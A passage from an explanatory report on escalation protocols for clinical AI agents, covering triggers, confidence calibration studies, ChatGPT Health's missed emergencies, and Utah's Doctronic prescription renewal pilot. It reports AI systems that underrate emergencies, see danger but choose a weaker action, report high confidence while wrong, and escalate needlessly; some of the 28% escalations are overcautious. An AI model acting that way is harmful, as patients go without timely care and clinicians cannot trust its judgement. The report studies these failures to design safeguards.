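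### Calls that nobody answers

Hospitals know from critical test results that a warning can be sent without reaching anyone who acts on it. When a laboratory finds a dangerously high potassium level, someone telephones the ward or the doctor who ordered the test, and often asks the listener to read the value back. But the doctor may have gone off shift, or the person who took the call may have left a note for a colleague who never saw it. *ClinGuard* describes a wider pattern in which referrals go out without confirmation that they arrived and test results are not followed up in time.

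When a patient deteriorates, staff may never call for help. Many hospitals have nurses score a patient's vital signs and call an emergency team if the score is above a set level. Even then, a nurse may hesitate because a doctor has just seen the patient, or because the last call was a false alarm and drew a complaint. Software that applies the rule automatically avoids this hesitation, but like the laboratory's, its message can fail to reach the right person.

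An escalation should count as confirmed only when a named clinician has accepted the case, since a delivery receipt or "read" mark shows only that the message reached a device or that someone opened it. If nobody accepts the case by the deadline, the system should automatically pass it to the next person, and the chain should end with a role that is staffed at all hours. A second deadline should run from acceptance to resolution, because a clinician can accept a case late in the day and forget it by morning. The log should record each of these times.

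The safe state has to remain safe for as long as the wait could last, so doing nothing until a clinician replies is safe only if the current treatment is safe. For this patient, a few more days on 20 units carry little risk. If the trigger had been a reading of 58, continuing with 20 units might be dangerous, and the safe state would have to include sending the patient the clinic's approved instructions for low glucose and a telephone number that someone answers.

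If the system stopped after changing the dose order but before messaging the patient, the chart would show the new dose while the patient still followed the old one. Most triggers should therefore fire before the order changes. When designers define the safe state for a later stop, they should specify whether the software restores the old order.

If a system misses an escalation trigger but refers the patient to a person by default, that person can still catch the error. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* includes five emergencies. The study's rule-based symptom checker, NHS 111 online, failed to send one of them, a sudden blockage of fluid in the eye, to the emergency department, but it recommended a call with a nurse, who had a chance to correct the error. Five cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

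### What can trigger an escalation

Each kind of trigger covers a different sort of trouble and has its own way of failing.

| Trigger | Example for the insulin agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clinical limit | A glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL | A reading of 71 passes, even after a week of falling values |
| Missing or old data | The kidney result is past its age limit | The software uses the date of import instead of the date of the blood draw |
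| Conflicting sources | The chart lists 20 units and the patient reports injecting 26 | The software has access to only one source |
| Low model confidence | The model rates its proposal as 60% certain | The model is wrong but reports high confidence |
| Tool failure | The medicine list does not load | An empty reply looks like "no medicines" |
| Request outside scope | The patient asks whether to stop a blood-pressure drug | The model answers as if the question were part of its task |
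| Patient distress | The patient writes that there is no point in going on | The trigger misses indirect wording |
| Request for a person | The patient asks to speak to a nurse | The agent keeps trying to solve the problem, or nobody staffs the line |

Fixed limits are the easiest to test, since an engineer can enter a reading just past the limit and see whether the run stops, but they ignore context. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* notes that alerts based on fixed limits often fail to reflect a patient's changing condition and contribute to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many.

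Tool failures need a monitor outside the agent, because an agent that has crashed can't call anyone. A separate program can check for a signal at the end of each run and raise the alarm when none arrives. A button that is always on the screen is a more dependable way to detect a patient's request to speak to a person than having a model interpret the patient's words.

Zheng and colleagues tested how language models respond to several of these conditions. They wrote 40 scenarios involving tasks such as updating notes, answering patients' messages and routing calls to a nurse line. Each scenario had a clean version and four flawed ones, with a missing fact, an outdated summary, a contradiction or a late warning sign. Each version was worded two ways, for a total of 400 synthetic cases. They tested five openly available models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. Even when the prompt told the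 models to look for these problems and warned that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one, they missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations that the study's labels required.

These were small models, and one author set the labels without clinician review, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. The types of error are more informative. One model asked for clarification in 70% of the cases that required escalation and escalated only 10%. Two others chose an acceptable action in over 90% of cases with an outdated summary. In cases with a contradiction, one of them never did and the other did in 12%. The cases with outdated summaries also included the current fact, which makes them easier than the insulin run, where the agent has no newer kidney result to compare with the old one.

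The researchers then added a controller outside the model that searched the text for signs of conflict, missing information and danger, and could override the model's choice. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%. But the search relied on set phrases, and it detected none of the 30 phrases that the researchers had reworded to avoid those patterns. It also raised false alarms, such as when a pattern meant to find a numb arm matched the words "pharmacy, lot number". A trigger that reads a structured field, such as the collection date of a blood test, avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on wording.

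Patients in distress rarely use set phrases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots recognised psychiatric emergencies from a single detailed message. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these trials, the chatbot had noted severe deterioration but chose the lower level because the message lacked a familiar sign such as active suicidal intent. Of all wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. A trigger based on these chatbots' judgement would catch most emergencies but also cause many unnecessary calls.

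### Stated confidence as a trigger

The software can ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and call a person when the rating falls below a cut-off. This works only if correct answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. For the cut-off to have a definite meaning, the ratings must also be well calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the answers rated 90 are correct.

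Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, measured how closely models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They grouped each model's answers by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and about 13 for GPT-4o. It also varied by specialty, from 4 points in skin disease to 14 in social and preventive medicine, so a confidence cut-off that a clinic tunes on one kind of case may be wrong for another.

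Exam questions normally contain the information needed to answer them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 such questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5 still chose one of the remaining wrong answers 81% of the time. Its average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69, so the rating gave some warning. Only 19% of its responses were wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The test is somewhat artificial, because a question can contain enough information even when the right option is missing. But the study found a similar problem in a separate test, where GPT-5's average confidence barely changed when the researchers left the options alone and added a warning that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis.

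Tests closer to an agent's work give similar results. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 16 agent systems investigate 750 cases in de-identified hospital records. The systems could answer yes or no, or report that data were lacking or that the case was medically ambiguous. Every system made the error of giving a definite answer when it should have deferred more often than the error of deferring when a definite answer was possible. Zheng and colleagues tried a rule based on confidence alone. After they tuned it on separate scenarios, the rule changed none of the five models' actions, so it prevented no missed escalations.

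Confidence ratings also tend to cluster at the top of the scale, and a cut-off can't separate cases that have the same score. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), models gave more than 99% of their answers a 4 or a 5, although accuracy generally rose with confidence. In the psychiatric test, all 23 missed emergencies had a "high" rating, as did nearly 96% of all rated answers.

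Larger models may help, but the evidence is mixed. Boie and colleagues found better calibration in GPT-5 than in its smaller versions. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested questions about medical images, found that larger models were more accurate but not better calibrated. Developers can also use the probability a model assigns internally to its answer instead of the confidence stated in its response. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities were generally better calibrated. But they are not always available, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5.

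It is therefore reasonable to add low confidence as a reason to escalate, but not to skip other checks because confidence is high. *ClinGuard* uses confidence this way, with a cut-off that might start at 0.9. Clinics are meant to tune the cut-off while the software runs in the background without acting, and to set it higher for irreversible actions.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether the assistant recommended care with the right urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers ran each in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms. In cases with one clearly correct answer,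 ChatGPT Health underrated 33 of 64 emergencies (52%), recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of non-urgent cases.

The 52% comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore not a general miss rate for emergencies, but it does show that the assistant could miss illnesses whose urgency depends on how they develop.

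The test format, which required a single-letter answer and allowed no questions, may also have affected the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the basic versions of the same four emergency descriptions. With the original format, 17% of responses were not urgent enough. When the models answered patient-style messages in free text, the figure was 50%, but in every one of those misses the model advised same-day care, which the scoring placed below "emergency department now". They didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results cast doubt on the precision of the 52% but don't provide a replacement figure.

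For escalation, the models' explanations matter more than their error rate. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then discounted it. A fixed rule on the carbon dioxide value could have triggered a call for help regardless of the model's overall judgement. The psychiatric chatbots and the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested also sometimes identified the danger but chose too weak an action.

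The safety message for suicidal patients was inconsistent too. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a patient described thoughts of taking pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case. Reassuring but irrelevant data can apparently suppress a trigger, so testers should include such data when they check triggers.

The study tested only whether the software recognised urgency, which is the protocol's trigger for calling a person. No clinician was waiting to receive cases and there was no deadline, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether anyone would answer a call. A clinic's agent with access to laboratory results and a nurse on duty might also do better or worse than a public assistant.

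### How likely an error has to be

A missed escalation is a case that needed a person and did not reach one. An excessive escalation takes a person's time when the agent's action was sound. Any imperfect trigger produces some of each, and the right balance depends on the consequences of each.

Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, H the harm if it is, r the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and C the cost of the review and the delay. If the agent proceeds, the expected harm is p × H. If it escalates, the reviewer misses a share 1 − r of the errors, so the expected harm falls to (1 − r) × p × H, but the clinic also pays C. The reduction in expected harm is r × p × H, so the agent should escalate when

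r × p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × H).

Suppose a wrong insulin dose is 200 times as bad as the burden of one review, so C is 1 and H is 200, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The threshold for calling a person is then an error probability of 1/160, or about 0.6%. For a misbooked appointment with H at 2, the threshold is about 63%, so the agent should call someone only if the booking is probably wrong.

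The threshold also rises when reviewers miss more errors. If they catch only 30%, it goes from 0.6% to 1.7%, because each review prevents less harm. The higher threshold means fewer calls even though the patient is in no less danger, so a clinic with such reviewers should first improve what they see. The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a sound action into a harmful one, and H, the value of avoiding an injury, has to be judged because it cannot be calculated.

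Zheng and colleagues penalised a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one and gave equal credit for each correct choice. That scoring favours escalation once the chance that a case needs a person exceeds 25%. A policy tuned to this ratio could score well on a benchmark and still let the system act on insulin without calling a person far too often.

A threshold of 0.6% also shows why stated confidence is a weak guide. The software would have to distinguish a 99.5% chance of being right from a 99% chance, but the best models in the study by Boie and colleagues were off by 6 percentage points on average. Even with perfect calibration, a cut-off of 0.9 would let through actions with a 10% chance of error, 16 times the threshold.

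If p is above the threshold in almost every run, the clinic needs a checkpoint. With the 1% error rate per step assumed earlier, about 3% of insulin runs contain an error before the dose change, so at these values a person should review every dose change. Escalation alone is reasonable only when automatic checks have brought the usual risk below the threshold and most of the remaining risk is in runs that a trigger can detect.

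### What escalation costs in clinicians' time

If agents complete 1,000 runs a day and escalate 20% of them, and each escalation takes four minutes, clinicians spend 800 minutes a day on them, or about 13 hours. One clinician working eight hours can handle 120 of the 200 cases, leaving 80 for the next day, when 200 more arrive. Two clinicians could keep up on average but would still fall behind when many cases came at once. The 20% is an assumption, and Utah's prescription renewal pilot has figures from actual use.

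When few runs need a person, even a fairly accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms. For two of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the controller caught 84% of the cases that required escalation but also escalated 15.5% of those that did not. If 10 of a clinic's 1,000 runs needed a person, a trigger with the same accuracy would catch about 8 of them and raise about 153 false alarms, so only about one call in 19 would be justified. Clinicians who receive such calls all day are likely to read them less carefully, which lowers r in the formula.

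*ClinGuard* tracks how often clinicians override the software, how often it escalates needlessly, and the near misses it catches. Counting false alarms alone is not enough, because a system that never called anyone would have none. If overrides pass a set ceiling, the cut-off is retested, and clinicians review any change before it takes effect.

### The insulin run

Most of the triggers would not have fired in the insulin run. No reading was below 70. The look-up worked, so there was no tool failure, and with only one kidney result in view, no sources conflicted. The patient hadn't asked for anything or expressed distress. Only the age limit on the kidney result would certainly have stopped the run before the dose change.

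A confidence rule might not have stopped the agent, because three consistent readings, a simple calculation and a real kidney result all supported the increase. A model that paid attention to the date might have reported lower confidence, but the evidence on missing information gives a clinic little reason to count on that.

The age rule would also take up clinicians' time. Many people with diabetes have their kidneys tested about once a year. If those tests are spread evenly over the year, a three-month limit would stop the runs of about three quarters of these patients at any time. With 1,000 runs a day for such patients, that would mean 750 escalations and 50 hours of clinicians' time each day. The clinic could set a longer limit for patients with stable kidney function and a shorter one for those with known kidney disease. Or the software could first request outside results or order a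 test under a physician-approved rule, and call a person only if no result arrives within a week.

The rule would also miss a variant of the same fault, in which the clinic's own result is two months old and the outside laboratory's is from last week. The run would pass the age check and raise the dose. The benchmark *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives its top safety score only to agents that, among other things, confirm possibly outdated record information with the patient. Before raising the dose, the insulin agent could ask whether anyone else has taken blood recently. A "yes" or "not sure" would trigger an escalation, and the clinician who took the case could then obtain the outside result.

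## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for patients in Utah. Under its plan, a physician approves every renewal in the first stage, reviews each one afterwards in the second, and checks only a sample in the third. The state has published the plan and some of the results, so readers can compare the promised safeguards with what happened.

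Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it agrees not to enforce certain rules against a company for a limited time and receives data in return. Its contract with Doctronic is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The pilot started that December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Many accounts date the agreement to January 2026, when the Utah Department of Commerce made it public in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

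The 12-month term therefore ended in late October 2026, unless the state granted the one extension of up to 12 months that the contract allows. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who renews your prescription?* (19 November 2026) describes the service as still open to patients, which suggests an extension but does not confirm one.

### From request to pharmacy

A patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Software reads the drug and dose from the picture, then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. The system asks the patient about the reason for the medicine, how well it works, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either renews the prescription for 30,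 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic.

The system is not allowed to start a medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. On Liu and Liu's scale, it works at A2 while a physician approves each renewal and would move to A3 once renewals go out before a physician reviews them. The contract lists 192 medicines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The list leaves out injectables, so the system could not renew the insulin in the hypothetical case. It includes metformin, a common diabetes tablet that the kidneys clear, so an outdated or missing kidney result can matter here too.

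### What the state agreed not to enforce

Under the waivers in Schedule A of the contract, the state's licensing division will not take action against the AI system's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not take action against a clinician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a pharmacist may therefore receive a renewal in the name of a clinician who has never seen the request.

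Other waivers concern Utah's telehealth law. That law requires providers to document a patient's history and symptoms, and the contract treats this requirement as met if the system follows its planned interview. The law also covers referring patients when they medically need it, and the contract treats following Doctronic's escalation protocol as enough. Doctronic wrote that protocol as part of the proposal that became Schedule B. Any weakness in the protocol therefore also weakens a legal protection.

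Privacy law still applies in full, and patients who suffer harm can still sue Doctronic.

### The three phases and what they count

Part 3C of Schedule B describes how physician review decreases as the pilot proceeds.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, technical success |
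| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, the whole system each year | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

Accounts of the pilot differ on what the number 250 refers to. Nonalgorithmic reports 250 requests in each group of medicines, while the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports 250 cases. The signed contract refers to patients and does not divide them by medicine. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so a later change might explain the discrepancy.

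Whether the 250 checks are counted across all medicines or within each class affects how much testing each medicine gets. The contract sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, including blood-pressure drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. If most of the first 250 patients want blood-pressure tablets, the system could start renewing anticoagulants without prior review after physicians had checked only a few of those renewals. Counting by class would require at least 2,250 checks before prior review could end for every class, and even 250 checks in a class could easily miss a rare harm.

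The contract requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with its system, but sets no level of agreement at which prior review ends. In an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce added that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but gave no numerical threshold. The department also promised review "soon after" the prescription in phase two, but the contract sets no deadline. If a physician reviewed a 90-day renewal after two months, the patient would already have taken two thirds of the tablets.

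The pilot was still in phase one in July 2026, the latest date for which a report gives the phase. Physicians were reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to switch to automated renewals soon, according to an Associated Press story, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. Nonalgorithmic's November essay describes the design of the phases but does not report a move to phase two, so the pilot may still be in phase one.

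### How a case reaches a physician

Part 3B of Schedule B lets patients ask for a physician at any point and lets pharmacists send any renewal to one. The system must escalate when a case exceeds preset limits on complexity, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests the medicine is causing harm. It must also escalate if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

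This covers what triggers an escalation and who receives it, but little else that an escalation protocol needs. The contract does not give values for the limits. It provides for immediate attention in urgent cases but sets no deadline for the physician's answer and lists no backup contact if the physician doesn't respond.

The protocol also doesn't define a safe state. By default, the patient gets no renewal while waiting, which is sensible if the prescription is out of date but could be harmful for someone with two blood-pressure tablets left on a Friday evening. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). As a partial remedy, the protocol could direct waiting patients to a pharmacist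 for this refill, but it doesn't.

If the software cannot match the patient to the prescription or read the label, the patient receives an email address for technical support rather than a referral to a physician. A worn label can therefore end a request that a physician might have resolved quickly.

### What Doctronic must report

Each month, Doctronic has to send the state:

- the number of renewal requests its system accepted and the number it denied
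- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- trends that its own physicians have noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without patients' identities
- information about complaints, assessments of the technology and its impact, and anything else relevant that the state requests

Doctronic must also report the results for each phase, any complaint and any harm to a patient that it becomes aware of. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the agreement.

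These reports would show a fall in agreement with physicians, but they need not include how long escalated patients waited or what happened to patients afterwards. Although the contract provides for patient satisfaction surveys in phase three, it doesn't require Doctronic to follow up on each patient's health after a renewal. The company may therefore never learn that a patient went to an emergency department because of a drug interaction.

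### Results up to October 2026

About three months into the pilot, the state had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

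In the state's May 2026 data, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. They judged 69% of the escalations right and 31% overcautious.

At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 280 escalations, of which about 193 would be justified and 87 would not. Roughly two in three justified is a good yield for an escalation system, but 280 escalations per 1,000 requests would still be a heavy workload for physicians.

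The system would recommend renewing the other 720, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those. In phase one, a physician can stop these 65 before they reach a pharmacy. In phase three, all 65 would go out, and a monthly check of 5–10% would on average include three to seven of them, possibly after the patients had started the tablets. Many of the disagreements may be harmless, as Doctronic's own risk ratings suggest, and the system may improve before phase three. But the May figures give little support for replacing prior review with a small sample.

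KUER, a public radio station, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published further data on 22 October 2026, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Of the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns and had both reviewers disagree with the AI.

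Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the system recommended renewal. The reason for the gap is not known. The May data may include only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the October total may also include people who failed the identity check, asked for a medicine not on the list or gave up halfway. The word "completed" is also ambiguous in a phase where a physician authorises every renewal. The two sets also cover different periods, so a change in the system or its users could explain part of the gap.

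The 13 flagged renewals are hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. If they reviewed 600, the flagged share would be about 2%, and it would be higher if they reviewed fewer. This share is not an injury rate, since a physician may have stopped a flagged renewal or the patient may have come to no harm.

Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. In the May data, agreement was 91% for recommended renewals, and about 85% overall if overcautious escalations count as disagreements. The 97% may come from a later period or a different definition. In its proposal, Doctronic also cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations that found 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, but that study provides little evidence about renewals.

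### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also wrote that a renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

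The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine data on agreement and escalation. They also described the board's role as advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

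The board is concerned about renewals without a fresh clinical assessment. The state's main argument in reply holds only for phase one, because it relies on a prior review that the plan later removes. The plan limits the number of refills before a patient must see a clinician, which partly answers the board, but the contract does not specify the limit.

Professional opposition continued in June, when the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in support of strong safeguards and physician oversight. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

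### Renewing without the patient's record

The system gets its information about the patient from a photograph, the Surescripts record and the patient's own answers. The Surescripts record can show that a pharmacy dispensed metformin in March, but not that a blood test in June found failing kidneys. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's EHR.

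The Office acknowledged that the EHR is most useful in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, and set out three options. Option A would allow an AI renewal only if the system could retrieve the EHR or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a new record. Under option B, Doctronic would recommend retrieving the EHR, with the appointment as an alternative, and would record the reason if the patient declined EHR retrieval or both. Option C would change nothing.

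The Office recommended option B, arguing that the list already excluded the medicines for which an EHR matters most. It also argued that other renewals often happen without a full record. Pharmacists issue emergency refills from dispensing histories, telehealth companies renew medicines for patients they have never met, and clinicians in busy practices approve batches of requests with little individual review. The Office acknowledged that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. Finally, it argued that the pilot would produce useful evidence.

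Metformin weakens the memorandum's claim that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The drug is on the list, and the same document gives it as an example of a drug for which a kidney result matters. The Office also worried that option A would exclude patients without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Those patients could still have accepted the free appointment, so option A would have excluded only people who declined it. However, a new record from a video visit would not contain last June's blood test either, so the visit would improve safety less than retrieving the old record.

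For a few drugs, the Office proposed much stricter rules, in effect accepting that an interview and a dispensing record are not enough. Patients on the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, or on clopidogrel, which also prevents clots, would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. They would also need current laboratory values on file and a physician's visit at about 90 days. The blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, would come off the list.

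Jaiswal and colleagues made the general objection in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026). Nonalgorithmic reports that they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and quotes their conclusion that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Schedule B supports this conclusion. The planned interview asks whether the patient has completed the appropriate laboratory tests, but a patient can truthfully answer yes without knowing that the result was bad.

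A rule can still escalate because a result is missing, as the age limit in the insulin example does. For metformin, the system could send every patient without a recent kidney result to a physician. Without access to laboratory data, however, it would send nearly every metformin patient, and the automation would save little work. The system would therefore also need access to the EHR to make a sensible rule practical.

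The same gap affects the results, because the contract doesn't require the reviewing physicians to look at anything beyond what the AI collected. If they see only the interview and the dispensing record, their agreement shows that they would make the same decision from the same incomplete information. Both would approve metformin for the patient with failing kidneys, and the case would count towards the 91%. To detect such errors, the state would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full records.

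### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient knows whom to complain to or sue, and the physician has a licence and malpractice insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that Utah's arrangement spreads responsibility among the developer, a contracted physician who may have reviewed only earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

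The contract makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating the system and for covering claims against the state that arise from the pilot. Schedule A protects the named prescriber from the licensing division, but does not bar an injured patient from suing.

In its memorandum, the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability, denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed that, for renewals, Doctronic delete the first two provisions and stop applying the cap. Jaiswal and colleagues still described such terms in August, along with compulsory individual arbitration, though they may have examined an earlier version.

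Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not settled who is liable for errors made by such AI, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case. It is also unclear whether the system needs federal clearance as a medical device, and the company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought it.

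### Outside evaluators and new pilots

The pilot began with no independent evaluation planned, which Mello criticised in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. By June 2026, the state was considering outside auditors, it told Reason magazine (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). On 5 October, the state announced a network of third-party evaluators and a clinical advisory network (FOX 13, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). It also signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

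It is unclear whether the network will evaluate Doctronic. Later that month, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing Doctronic's data for the state. Nonalgorithmic contrasts these volunteers with an official auditor. Volunteers can find errors, but an outside evaluator with access to full patient records could address the weakness in the agreement figures.

The state approved three new pilots on the same day, and their terms suggest that it had responded to some of the criticism. August AI will renew about 148 medicines, starting with the lower-risk ones. FOX 13 reports that August AI's programme has better EHR integration, clearer liability provisions and third-party evaluation. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems, and that physical therapists will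 review the plans at first. HealthDay notes that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's by choosing new treatments instead of renewing old ones. It can prescribe only eight topical acne medicines. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 weekly, then checks at least 10% each month. These groups are smaller than Doctronic's, but the weekly reviews limit how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Nolla met with the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

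### Patient records after a renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues also wrote that the state had relieved Doctronic of the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it to the patient. Schedule A confirms this. Under section 16(A)(3), the system does not have to "generate, maintain, and make available" the records that Utah's telehealth law would otherwise require. Any other law on medical records still applies unless the contract expressly waives it.

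Doctronic's contract binds it to the plan in Schedule B, where it promised that "every decision point" would be logged and available for review. But the plan does not define a decision point, set how long Doctronic must keep the entries or identify who may see them. Doctronic also agreed not to store patient data beyond what continuity of care and quality assurance require. This protects privacy but leaves the company to decide what an investigator might need.

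Suppose a patient on metformin falls seriously ill two months after a renewal. The pharmacy's record shows the drug, the dose and the date. Doctronic's log might contain the patient's exact answers and the guideline the system applied, or only a line confirming that laboratory tests were complete. The contract entitles the state to any relevant information it requests, but it gives no such right to the patient or the physician now treating them, who have the most urgent need to know what the system asked and what the patient answered.

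## What the audit log has to record

Doctronic promised to log "every decision point", but how useful that log is depends on what each entry contains. An entry can be accurate and still omit the fact that explains an error. A clinic that runs the insulin agent will also have several records of each run, kept in different systems for different purposes, and people tend to call all of them "the log".

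### Four records of the same run

The EHR access log shows which account opened or changed which part of a patient's chart, and when. Hospitals keep it mainly to protect privacy, for example to find out whether an employee looked up a neighbour. For the insulin run, it would show that the agent's account searched for a kidney result at 18:02 and changed the insulin order nine seconds later, but not why the dose went up.

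The clinical note is for clinicians who continue the patient's care, and they can find the current dose there. But the agent wrote the note, so "kidney function and medicines reviewed" repeats the agent's mistake instead of exposing it.

The technical trace is the engineers' record of every call to the model or to a tool, with timings, errors and sometimes the full input and output text. If it includes that text, it contains the date of the kidney result, because the EHR returned the date with the value. However, finding the date can mean searching pages of machine-readable text, and engineers may keep traces for only a few weeks or store only a sample of runs. A trace also doesn't normally name the physician who approved the dosing rule.

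The decision record covers one consequential decision, such as the dose change. It records the information the software had, what it proposed, which rule applied, and who or what released the step. If the record's designer leaves out a fact, that fact may not be recorded anywhere else. The decision record should also be checked against the other records. The agent's software can record that it sent an order, but the EHR provides independent evidence that the order arrived.

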